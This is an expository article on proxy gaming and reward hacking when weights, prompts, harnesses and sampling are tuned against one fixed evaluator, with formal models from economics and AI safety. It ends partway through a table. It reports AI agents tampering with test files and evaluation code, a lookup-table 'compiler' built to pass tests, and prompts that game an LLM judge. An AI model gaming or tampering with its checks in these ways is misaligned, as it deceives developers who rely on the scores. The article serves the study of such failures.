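# Proxy gaming when several levers are tuned against one fixed evaluator

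## What levers, evaluators and proxy gaming are

Proxy gaming is raising a measured score through errors or omissions in the measurement, without improving at the task the score is meant to measure. In AI development, it can arise wherever a score guides an optimiser, which may be a training algorithm, a search program or another language model. The optimiser changes some part of an AI system, a test scores the system's behaviour, and the optimiser keeps the changes that raise the score. Gaming does not require intent. A blind search with no representation of the test can game it by keeping whatever scores well.

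Most of the literature uses the term "reward hacking" rather than "proxy gaming". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, specification gaming and reward tampering among the synonyms and closely related terms. A well-known formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which the survey cites, requires true performance to fall while the optimiser works on the imperfect reward. Proxy gaming is broader, since it also covers cases where the score rises but true performance stays the same.

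### An agent that repairs software

An agent that repairs software, for example, receives a description of a bug and a copy of the faulty code. Its language model reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the program. A test suite then runs the patched program on chosen inputs, compares the results with the expected ones, and returns pass or fail.

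*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, describes how researchers build such tasks in bulk. They start from a change that programmers merged into a public project to resolve a reported issue. They separate the fix from its tests, restore the broken code, and write a script that runs the tests. They accept the script only if it fails on the broken code and passes once they apply the original fix. This check confirms that the tests distinguish those two versions of the program, but it doesn't establish whether they will give the right result on a version that an agent writes.

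Suppose a developer tests the agent on 200 of these bugs and scores it by the share for which its patch passes the suite. The suite and the script that runs it are the evaluator. The developer can raise the score by changing the model's weights, the prompt, the tools, or the number of answers the agent samples before it submits one. These are levers, a word Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) use in *SIA* for the parts of an agent that their self-improving system can change.

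The weights are the model's numerical parameters, which developers change by training. In training by reward, the agent tries to fix each bug many times, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives its bug-solving agent +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise, which is about the simplest rule possible. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the steps taken in successful attempts more probable. The new weights affect how the agent handles every later bug, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading them.

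The harness is the code and text around the model, including the prompt and tools. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, also include memory, verification rules and permission policies. A harness edit can be inspected because it is a changed instruction or a few changed lines of code, but its effect on behaviour can still be surprising. Hebbar and colleagues list the grader as a component of the agent, along with the prompt and the code that extracts the answer, so somebody has to decide where the system ends and its evaluator begins.

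The number of samples is another lever, and changing it alters neither the weights nor the prompt. In best-of-n selection, the agent produces n patches for the same bug and returns the one that scores highest. If each attempt passes with probability 0.1 and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. Raising n from 1 to 10 therefore lifts the score from 10% to about 65%, provided the agent can check its patches with the evaluator before it submits one.

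### The improvement loop

The procedure that tunes these levers is short:

1. Propose a change to one or more levers.
2. Run the changed system on the bugs and compute the score.
3. Keep the change if the score rose; otherwise go back to the previous version.
4. Repeat from the version now in force.

Zhang and colleagues built a loop of this kind for harnesses and ran it on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues. Their system runs the agent on one set of tasks, groups the failures by apparent cause, and has the agent's own model propose several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one cause. It then scores every edited harness on that set and on a second set whose records the model never sees when proposing edits. The system keeps an edit if neither score drops and at least one rises. It merges the kept edits into the next harness and repeats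 the process. The model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed throughout.

Training by reward repeatedly adjusts the weights toward a higher average reward, with no explicit step at which anyone accepts or rejects a change. Best-of-n goes through the loop once to produce a single answer, generating n candidates, scoring them and keeping the one with the highest score. The score plays the same role in all of these procedures, so it makes sense to study them together.

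Optimisation pressure is how strongly and widely the optimiser searches for higher scores. It increases with more rounds, more candidates per round, longer training, a larger n, or permission to edit more of the system. It has no common unit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares weights, selection and prompts as ways of optimising one score. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may hardly change it. Limiting the size of edits therefore does not reliably limit how much behaviour changes.

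### Score, true value and the gap between them

True value is how well the agent does the intended task. For the repair agent, a patch has true value 1 if it really fixes the bug and damages nothing else, and 0 if not. The suite's verdict is the proxy, the measured score used in its place. Write $R(x,y)$ for the true value of patch $y$ on bug $x$ and $\hat{R}(x,y)$ for the verdict. In Wahi's notation, averaging over bugs and attempts gives the true performance $J$ and the measured performance $\hat{J}$ of a version $\pi$ of the agent, and the proxy gap is

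$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

If 70% of patches pass and 60% are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. In their survey, Wang and colleagues subtract the pass rate from the correct rate, so the same overstatement is negative.

With pass/fail verdicts the gap splits into two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a wrong patch that the suite accepts; a false fail is a correct patch that it rejects. Everything else cancels, which leaves

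$$g = \Pr(\text{false pass}) - \Pr(\text{false fail}).$$

A small gap is weaker evidence of a good evaluator than it looks, because false passes and false fails offset each other. The 10-point gap might come from 15% false passes and 5% false fails. An evaluator that wrongly passes 10% of all patches and wrongly fails another 10% has a gap of zero but is wrong about one patch in five.

A large gap doesn't prove gaming either. An examiner who adds five marks to every paper always has a gap of five but still ranks the candidates perfectly, so choosing the top-scoring candidate does no harm. Wahi makes the same point with a proxy equal to true value plus a constant, and therefore suggests reporting the change in the gap from its starting value, along with separate values for $J$ and $\hat{J}$. The gap is also meaningful only if $J$ and $\hat{J}$ are on the same scale.

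In practice, developers cannot measure $J$ directly, so they estimate it by expert review or by tests from another source. These estimates are also proxies. The Qwen Team argue that this is unavoidable, because the person who wants the software often cannot state every expectation until a counterexample exposes a missing one.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart ran into a problem of this kind at the Bank of England. In 1970 the Bank published his finding of a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries between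 1972 and 1974. He adds that the relation almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

This was the basis of what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. In its usual form, Goodhart's law holds that a regularity found in past data tends to break down once people use it to control events. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

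Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations. These regularities depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Similarly, for the repair agent, passing the tests may have been good evidence of a sound fix when the patches came from programmers trying to fix the bug, but that doesn't guarantee it still is once an optimiser selects patches for passing.

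Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald T. Campbell formulated in the 1970s, adds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it was meant to monitor. His example was school testing, where scores that become the goal of teaching lose their value as indicators and also make the teaching worse. Both laws are adages that don't specify how fast a measure degrades or under what conditions. The generous examiner shows that an imperfect measure can remain useful as a target.

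### Four ways a score can rise

Say the repair agent's score goes from 50% to 60% after a round of changes. Four different things could have happened, alone or mixed.

The agent may be doing better work. When Zhang and colleagues ran their loop with the model GLM-5, the edits it kept mainly helped the agent preserve its environment settings between commands and move sooner from exploring to writing and testing code. A repair agent with those habits should fix more bugs on any reasonable test.

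A higher score may also be due to luck. The agent fixes some bugs only about half the time, and on a finite test, a run in which it happens to fix more of them looks the same as progress. A developer who keeps the best of several noisy scores therefore tends to overstate the improvement, which *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) calls "selection optimism". Zhang and colleagues report gains of 3.5 to 22.0 percentage points for three models on SWE-bench Verified. These gains may be partly overstated in this way, since the scores on both sets of tasks helped decide which edits were kept.

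The patches may instead benefit from something that the evaluator omits or misjudges. For example, if a calendar program crashes on 29 February and the test suite tries only 29 February 2024, a patch that returns the right answer for that one date passes, but the program still crashes in 2028. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a larger case among agents that build software from scratch, where a 2,900-line "compiler" was really a lookup table of the test inputs. In misjudgement, the evaluator checks the relevant feature but gets it wrong. The Qwen Team mention tests whose expected output contains a typo, so that only a patch with the same typo passes. Wahi reports a production case with a language model as judge. A revised prompt adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary and raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision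 at finding defects did not change.

Finally, the agent may interfere with the evaluator, for example by rewriting a test file so that it always passes. The Qwen Team reviewed one of its models' attempts at training tasks and found that 3.69% involved tampering with the tests and 8.25% involved tampering with the evaluation code. Those attempts passed less often than average (47% and 41%, against 60% overall), so the tampering rates measure behaviour that could allow gaming, not successful gaming.

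Proxy gaming includes interference and exploiting an omission or misjudgement, but not better work or luck. Luck also opens a proxy gap, but it isn't gaming because the system didn't exploit a flaw in the suite to earn the extra points, and nothing in the system would earn them again. The taxonomy of Wang and colleagues covers only gaming, at four levels. Interference corresponds to their environment level, and the surface features, shortcuts and judges' blind spots at the other three are mostly things an evaluator omits or misjudges.

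Sometimes a developer can't tell whether a case is proxy gaming without first settling the success criterion, the rule for what counts as having done the task. In about 4% of the attempts that the Qwen Team reviewed, the agent retrieved the published solution, and 72% of those attempts passed. A copied fix is fine if the task is to get the program working, but the pass is weak evidence if the score is supposed to show that the agent can repair bugs nobody has solved yet. The Qwen Team count such retrieval as reward hacking.

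*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) describes a different difficulty. Automatic prompt optimisers found prompts that made answers more accurate but broke an explicit rule about output format, because the model now wrote out its reasoning before the structured answer. The accuracy gain was real, but whether true value rose depends on how much the format mattered, which varied with the output length the deployment allowed.

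### What "fixed" and "external" mean

An evaluator is fixed when its scoring rule stays the same while the levers change. For the repair agent, that means the same tests, script and threshold in every round. A fixed evaluator can be inaccurate, and the agent may be able to see all its tests. It can also be nondeterministic, like a language model that grades patches against an unchanging rubric but gives different marks from run to run. Wahi contrasts adaptation to a fixed evaluator with co-adaptation, in which developers also revise the scorer in response to what the system does. Interference can make it unclear whether an evaluator is fixed. If the agent rewrites the test files, the scoring rule changes even if the developer still runs them with the same command.

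"External" can mean that someone else wrote the evaluator, that the optimiser cannot see it, that the agent cannot alter it, or that its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. An evaluator can have one of these properties without the others. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests without seeing the repair attempt, and the tests stay fixed while another agent revises the code. Both agents can still misread the bug report in the same way, so their mistakes can be related.

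## What a single score leaves unmeasured when there are many levers

A developer who gives the repair agent a new tool usually keeps the old test suite. This may be risky, according to an argument from the economics of pay. The suite doesn't test everything that matters, and the optimiser does whatever raises the score, sometimes making the untested things worse. Each new lever also has consequences that nobody has written a test for, so the system should drift further from what the developer wanted as more levers are tuned against the same score. Every step of this argument has exceptions, some of them large.

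### The linear model from contract theory

Contract theory studies how to pay people whose effort the employer can't observe directly. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why a firm might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and paying for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. George Baker studied performance measures that reward the wrong mix of actions, and his 2002 paper describes the problem using two vectors and the angle between them.

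Let $a_i$ be how far the optimiser pushes lever $i$. Each unit of push adds $g_i$ to the score and $f_i$ to true value. Pushing costs half the squared length of $a$, so each further unit costs more than the last. The optimiser therefore maximises

$$g\cdot a-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $g_i-a_i$, which is zero at $a=g$. The optimiser pushes each lever exactly as far as its effect on the score warrants, and $f$ has no influence on the choice. The score comes out as $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and the true value as

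$$f\cdot g=\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. At 0° the score rewards the right mix of levers. At 90° all the effort produces no value, and beyond that it does damage. The length of $g$ determines how hard the optimiser pushes.

For an AI system, the cost term might be computing time, or a penalty that keeps training close to the original model. It is quadratic for convenience, but some cost of this kind is necessary, because without one the optimiser would push every lever that affects the score without limit.

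Suppose the repair agent has two levers, with $f=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,0.8)$. The suite gives slightly too little weight to the second lever, but the angle between $f$ and $g$ is only about 6°. The score is 1.64, the value is 1.8, and the value net of cost is 0.98, compared with a maximum of 1 if the optimiser had used $f$ itself. Suppose we add a third lever, such as a tool that makes it easy to write patches for particular test inputs. The table shows the results for several values of its effect on true value, $f_3$, and on the score, $g_3$. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

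| Third lever | Score | Value | Value net of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.64 | 1.80 | 0.98 |
| $f_3=-0.5,\ g_3=1.5$ | 3.89 | 1.05 | −0.895 |
| $f_3=0,\ g_3=1.5$ | 3.89 | 1.80 | −0.145 |
| $f_3=0.5,\ g_3=0.5$ | 1.89 | 2.05 | 1.105 |
| $f_3=-0.5,\ g_3=0$ | 1.64 | 1.80 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the score more than doubles and the angle widens to about 69°, but the value falls by over 40%, so the developer would have done better to leave the agent alone. In the third row, the lever has no effect on the task. The score rises just as much, and the only loss comes from pushing the lever.

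The last two rows are the exceptions. A tool that reports crashes more clearly might have $f_3=g_3=0.5$, and then the extra lever raises everything. The optimiser doesn't move a lever that could do harm but has no effect on the score, because it gains nothing by doing so. In general, a lever adds $g_i(f_i-g_i/2)$ to net value, regardless of how many levers there are. A useful lever therefore helps as long as the score doesn't overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

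The developer could also leave the harmful lever in place and multiply the score by $b$ to make the optimiser respond less strongly to it. The optimiser then picks $a=bg$, and the best choice of $b$ is $f\cdot g/\lVert g\rVert^2$. With the harmful third lever, this is about 0.27, which raises net value to only 0.14. Removing the lever brings net value back to 0.98. Weaker incentives limit the damage, but they also make the optimiser use the two good levers less.

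This version of the model leaves out the diversion of effort that concerned Holmstrom and Milgrom, because each lever has its own cost and the third takes nothing away from the first two. If the total cost instead can't exceed the 0.82 that the original two levers used, the useless lever with $f_3=0$ and $g_3=1.5$ lowers value from 1.8 to about 1.17 because it uses part of the budget. The harmful one lowers it to 0.68. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the levers compete for a limited resource. The model also adds the levers' effects together, which is wrong when one lever changes what another does.

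### When an incomplete score is safe to optimise

Scores usually leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with legal contracts, which are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance or afford to write it all down. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Some narrow tasks are exceptions. For example, a formal proof can establish that a sorting routine always returns its input in the right order, which is nearly all most people want from its output.

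But an incomplete score isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no switch can do this, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because neglecting the kitchen never outweighs gaining another room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would prefer the reverse. Coarse weights can be safe too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally does no harm. But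 if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards favour cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases depend on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that they disappear once policies can vary continuously in every direction. On any set of policies that contains an open region, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions point in different directions, some step always raises one and lowers the other.

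In the two-lever example above, moving the first lever up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.11 is such a step, because it raises the score by 0.012 while lowering value by 0.01. This score is therefore hackable, even though an optimiser that maximises it gets 98% of the best possible net value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also criticises the definition, arguing that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards clearly unrelated to the task.

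For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't just reproduce its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. Along a line, any linear reward rises, falls or stays constant, so two non-constant rewards must rank the policies either identically or in reverse.

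The finite case covers an optimiser that picks from a fixed list of harness edits, but the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the developer's test suite may not be one. Weight training looks more like the continuous case, though the fit isn't exact. An open region requires that behaviour can be adjusted separately in each situation, and a language model may be unable to do this because it uses the same weights in all of them.

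Under this definition, adding a lever can make an unhackable score hackable, but not the reverse. The new lever enlarges the set of policies the optimiser can reach. Any pair of policies that the proxy ranked wrongly is still in the set, and the new policies may create more such pairs. Whether the optimiser will find the new pairs depends on how it searches, which the definition doesn't cover.

### Omitted attributes and shared resources

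An omission from the score does more harm when the optimiser can raise the score by reducing what it omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by $L$ attributes, each of which a person wants more of. The proxy includes only $J<L$ of them. They ask under what conditions optimising any such proxy must eventually make the person arbitrarily badly off.

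The theorem has several conditions:

- A single constraint limits the attributes jointly, and raising any attribute uses up some of it. At the limit, getting more of one thing requires having less of another.
- For any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a bounded, closed set. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
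- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The optimiser keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value, or rises without limit if there is no highest value.

Under these conditions, optimising any continuous proxy that increases in each attribute it includes will eventually lower utility to any given level, whichever algorithm is used, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the condition on good and feasible states fails, some proxy can be fully optimised in a way that keeps returning utility to an acceptable level.

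The paper illustrates its model with a system that ranks posts, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the ranking starts with 5 of each, for a utility of 20, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can go below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.07 of each measured attribute and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. This loss is bounded, because the unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can become very bad.

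The theorem assumes a shared constraint, which may not hold in a particular case. A repair agent has a limited number of steps and can attend to a limited amount of text, so time spent on passing tests may leave less for making the code readable. But if the harness discards correct patches because of a parsing mistake, fixing the parser raises the score without sacrificing anything the developer cares about. The theorem is about attributes of the world, not the number of levers. A new lever makes things worse if it opens a new or easier way to raise the score by sacrificing an attribute the score omits.

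Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the optimiser must hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy matches utility for the measured ones, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to do because the omitted attributes are often the ones nobody has listed. The second remedy lets the person revise the proxy as the optimiser works. For small steps, a proxy made of the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of the shared resource leads to improvement, as long as the optimiser wastes nothing. If it can waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

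### Scores that cover everything in the wrong proportions

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what can still go wrong when a proxy measures every attribute. Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth (2026) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that drop attributes entirely. A proxy might instead respond to all of them but combine them more simply than people do. Cross and colleagues study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute that human value increases with but may trade them off at different rates.

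In their example, human value is $2a+b$ and the proxy is $a+2b$. How much value people lose when the proxy is maximised depends on which combinations of $a$ and $b$ are possible. If the combinations fill a quarter of a disc of radius 1, the point that maximises the proxy gives people about 1.79 out of a possible 2.24, or 80%. The linear model gives the same figure, since the cosine of the angle between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is 0.8. If the combinations fill a triangle, with $a+b$ at most 1, maximising the proxy means putting everything into $b$, and people get 1 out of a possible 2.

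For a bounded set of possibilities, Cross and colleagues prove an exact condition for the worst case. It depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of points from which no attribute can rise without another falling. There is a tradeoff proxy that drives human value to $\eta$ or below as optimisation becomes unlimited, whichever optimiser is used, if and only if people value some point on the frontier at $\eta$ or less. In their restaurant example, an agent receives accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, but a tradeoff proxy that rewards both can still lead it to serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction.

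As Cross and colleagues note, this result shows that a bad proxy exists but doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one. It also allows any continuous increasing proxy, including elaborate ones built to peak at the worst frontier point, so it doesn't show that simple weightings like the one above are disastrous. Optimizing a score that includes every attribute also takes the system to the frontier, where improving one attribute means worsening another, while a score that omits an attribute doesn't guarantee this.

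Adding a readability check to the repair agent's test suite fills one gap in what the score measures, but it doesn't settle how many failed tests a readable patch is worth. The developer sets that trade-off, perhaps without noticing, whenever they combine two checks into one score.

### When a scoring rule can elicit the right effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show that gaming does not always win, even when it raises each measure with less effort than honest work does. In their model, an agent divides a budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features those actions produce, and the score must not fall when a feature rises.

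In their classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 units to a test mark and 2 to a homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Studying is therefore the less efficient way to raise either mark alone. But to match one hour of studying on both marks, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. When the two marks have equal weight, studying is the best use of the time. If marks rise in proportion to effort, this holds for any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds. If the teacher puts all the weight on the test, cheating becomes the best use of the time.

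In general, whether a scoring rule can elicit a desired action $j$ depends on the least total effort, spent on any mix of actions, that does at least as well as one unit of $j$ on every feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this minimum $\kappa_j$. If it is below 1, the agent can always replace $j$ with that mix and have effort to spare, so no scoring rule of this kind can elicit $j$. If it equals 1, a weighted sum of the features can get the agent to put all its effort into $j$. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that if any increasing rule can elicit a mixture of actions, some weighted sum can too.

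A new lever gives the agent another action to substitute, so it can lower $\kappa_j$ but never raise it. Suppose a student finds a way to steal the answers to both the test and the homework, and each hour of stealing adds 3 units to each mark. Two-thirds of an hour of stealing now matches an hour of studying, and no choice of weights will get the student to study. New evidence has the opposite effect. For example, an oral exam that rewards studying but not theft adds a feature the substitute has to match, which can raise $\kappa_j$ back to 1.

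So one score can work for many levers, provided it combines features that honest work raises together and that no shortcut raises with as little effort. For a repair agent, these might be the visible tests, tests from a second source and a check that the patch doesn't refer to particular test inputs. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the evaluator knows how much every action contributes to every feature. In practice, a developer rarely knows this for the shortcuts people have already found, let alone for the ones a new tool will make possible. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume the agent finds the best response to the rule, but a real optimiser may stop at a shortcut that is easy to find.

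### Do unmeasured consequences outgrow evaluation?

None of these results implies that distortion must grow with the number of levers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it does, at least for tools. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among $N$ aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers $K<N$. Effort on each aspect improves only that aspect, with diminishing returns. The agent responds partly to the evaluation's weights and partly to the developer's true weights, which training has instilled to some degree.

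Their first proposition, that the agent puts less effort than it should into the uncovered aspects, is sound and close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom had already shown. The evaluation gives the agent an extra reason to put effort into every covered aspect, and because the budget is fixed, any effort added there has to come from the uncovered ones. Their further claim that some value is always lost needs a condition they don't list for it. If one covered aspect matters so much that the ideal plan would spend the whole budget on it, the agent does that and no value is lost.

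The proposition about tools rests on counting. Each tool adds at least one aspect that needs evaluation, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Wang and Huang assume that a constant fraction $\alpha$ of all pairs of tools interact, each adding another aspect, such as whether the output of one tool suits the next. With $T$ tools there are then at least

$$N(T)\ge T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

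aspects. Covering each one costs at least some fixed amount. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than $T^2$, the covered share $K/N$ falls toward zero. Suppose one pair in ten interacts and the developer writes one check per tool. Coverage is at most 69% with 10 tools, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

The algebra is right, and three assumptions carry it.

The first assumption is that a constant fraction of tool pairs interact. Wang and Huang defend it on the grounds that tools with no interactions would be pointless to combine, but tools can interact without a constant fraction of all pairs doing so. If each tool interacts with at most five others, there are at most 2.5 interacting pairs per tool, so a budget proportional to the number of tools can grow as fast as the number of interacting pairs.

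They also assume that evaluation spending won't grow quadratically. They call this the normal case because adding a tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, while checking it against all the existing tools takes more work each time. The proposition depends on this assumption, which is economically plausible but is still a forecast about budgets.

The third assumption, that each aspect needs its own check, is the most doubtful. An end-to-end test can exercise many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that an overall score is a single number and so covers only one dimension. But in the linear model the score is always one number, however many levers there are, and when $g=f$ it leads the optimiser to exactly the right choice. The score needs to move with true value. It may well fail to do so when quality has thousands of aspects, but the number of aspects alone doesn't prove that it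 fails.

Even where coverage does fall toward zero, the loss may not grow, because the uncovered interactions might matter so little that neglecting all of them has almost no effect. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage, citing their first proposition for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls. But that proposition compares the agent with the ideal, not one level of coverage with another.

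The paper's "distortion index" has a similar problem. It divides the agent's effective weight on an aspect by the developer's true weight. According to the paper, if returns to effort are the same for every aspect, an index above 1 on a covered aspect means that the agent puts too much effort there. Suppose three aspects each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation covers two of them, with weights of 1.1 and 10. Suppose also that the agent's effective weight is the average of the evaluation weight and the true weight, and that quality grows with the square root of effort. The first aspect then has an index of 1.05, which implies too much effort, but it receives only 3.5% of the effort instead of the ideal third because the second aspect takes nearly everything. An aspect's index is informative only in comparison with the other aspects' indices.

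Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability an agent starts to spend effort on making its output harder to evaluate, so that a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off. Their argument assumes that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and it needs a condition on the net benefit of manipulation that they haven't verified in general. To test their claim about tools, they propose giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring quality on aspects that the evaluation ignores, but they report no results from this experiment.

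## How wider search finds more of an evaluator's errors

A shortcut that the test suite wrongly rewards does no harm until an optimiser finds and keeps it. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability doesn't account for this, because it depends only on whether a harmful switch between policies exists. Wahi distinguishes a lever's reach, which is the set of behaviours it can produce within a given budget, from the search, which may or may not find the high-scoring behaviours in that set. Optimisation pressure can grow through greater reach or through more search.

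### Reach and search

Suppose one in a thousand of the repair agent's patches is a shortcut that recognises the test suite's inputs and returns the expected outputs. Best-of-n selection can return only what the agent already produces. With ten samples, the chance that at least one is the shortcut is about 1%. With a thousand samples it is 63%, although the agent hasn't changed. A prompt can lead the agent to the shortcut in one step, for instance by telling it to read the test file first and make sure every listed case passes.

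Weight training can make an agent routinely take a shortcut that it would practically never have taken before. The shortcut was usually already possible, because a language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to every finite sequence of text that its decoding rules permit.

Optimisers often fail to find the highest-scoring behaviour available to them. An ideal optimiser never scores lower when its set of allowed behaviours grows, because it can keep its old choice, but a real one may fail to find an equally good choice in the larger set. A prompt optimiser can therefore outscore a training run even if the weights could imitate anything the prompt does. Wahi cites comparisons with mixed results. The prompt optimiser GEPA did well against reinforcement learning (training by reward) with fewer trial runs, while Liu and colleagues (2026) found reinforcement learning better at discovering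 loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. Their social-media example shows a 25-fold gap, which Wahi warns against treating as a general multiplier.

### A limit based on behavioural distance

To compare levers at all, we need a measure of how much each one changes what the system does. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the system before the change and $\pi$ the system after it, the behavioural distance is

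$$d(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The distance is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is zero if behaviour hasn't changed, and infinite if the new system does something the old one could never do. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the agent has two possible patches for a bug, an honest one and the shortcut, and the shortcut's probability rises from 1% to 50%, the distance is about 1.61 nats.

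Let $e=\hat R-R$ be the evaluator's error on a single output, and suppose it always lies in an interval of width $M$. Then the proxy gap $g$ obeys

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}.$$

The proof has two steps. First, moving probability from some outputs to others changes the average error by at most $M$ times the amount moved. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that amount to $\sqrt{d/2}$.

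In the example, if the shortcut is the suite's only mistake, the error is always 0 or 1 and $M=1$. The gap rises by 0.49, while the bound allows 0.90. If the suite can also fail correct patches, $M=2$ and the bound is 1.80, which is nearly useless because a pass/fail gap always lies between −1 and 1. The bound is more informative for small changes. At a distance of 0.02 with $M=1$, the gap can move by at most 0.1.

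The bound limits how far the score and the true value can disagree, but it doesn't guarantee better performance on the task. It holds for weights, prompts and selection, provided someone measures or restricts $d$. Capping the number of edited lines doesn't measure or restrict it. Measuring $d$ can be hard because it may require output probabilities that a hosted model's provider doesn't release, and estimates over long outputs are noisy.

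### Larger sets and farther sets

Wahi's paper also proves that if set $B$ contains every policy in set $A$, then the largest proxy gap in $B$ is at least as large as the largest in $A$. This is because the policy with the largest gap in $A$ is also in $B$.

A new lever leaves all the old policies available, so it can't lower the worst-case gap or make a hackable score unhackable. But we can't infer from this what the optimiser will find, or whether true value will rise along the way. The argument also requires the new set of policies to contain the whole old set. A developer who replaces prompt tuning with weight training, or splits a fixed computing budget between them, may end up with two sets that only overlap.

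If one set of policies contains another, its largest gap between expected score and true value is at least as large, but reaching farther from the base policy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there are three possible outputs, all with true value 0, and the evaluator wrongly gives the middle one a score of 1. The base policy chooses each with probability 1/3, so its gap is 1/3. Set $A$ contains the base and the policy (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). Set $B$ contains the base and (1/3, 0.4, 4/15). The second policy in $A$ is about 0.280 nats from the base, some twenty times farther than the one in $B$, at 0.013. Yet the largest gap in $A$ is still the base's 1/3, because the second policy chooses the wrongly scored output less often than the base does. The second policy in $B$ chooses it more often, which raises the largest gap there to 0.4.

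### Five outputs and two flawed scores

Wahi works through a larger example with five outputs. It is arithmetic on invented distributions, not an experiment on language models.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
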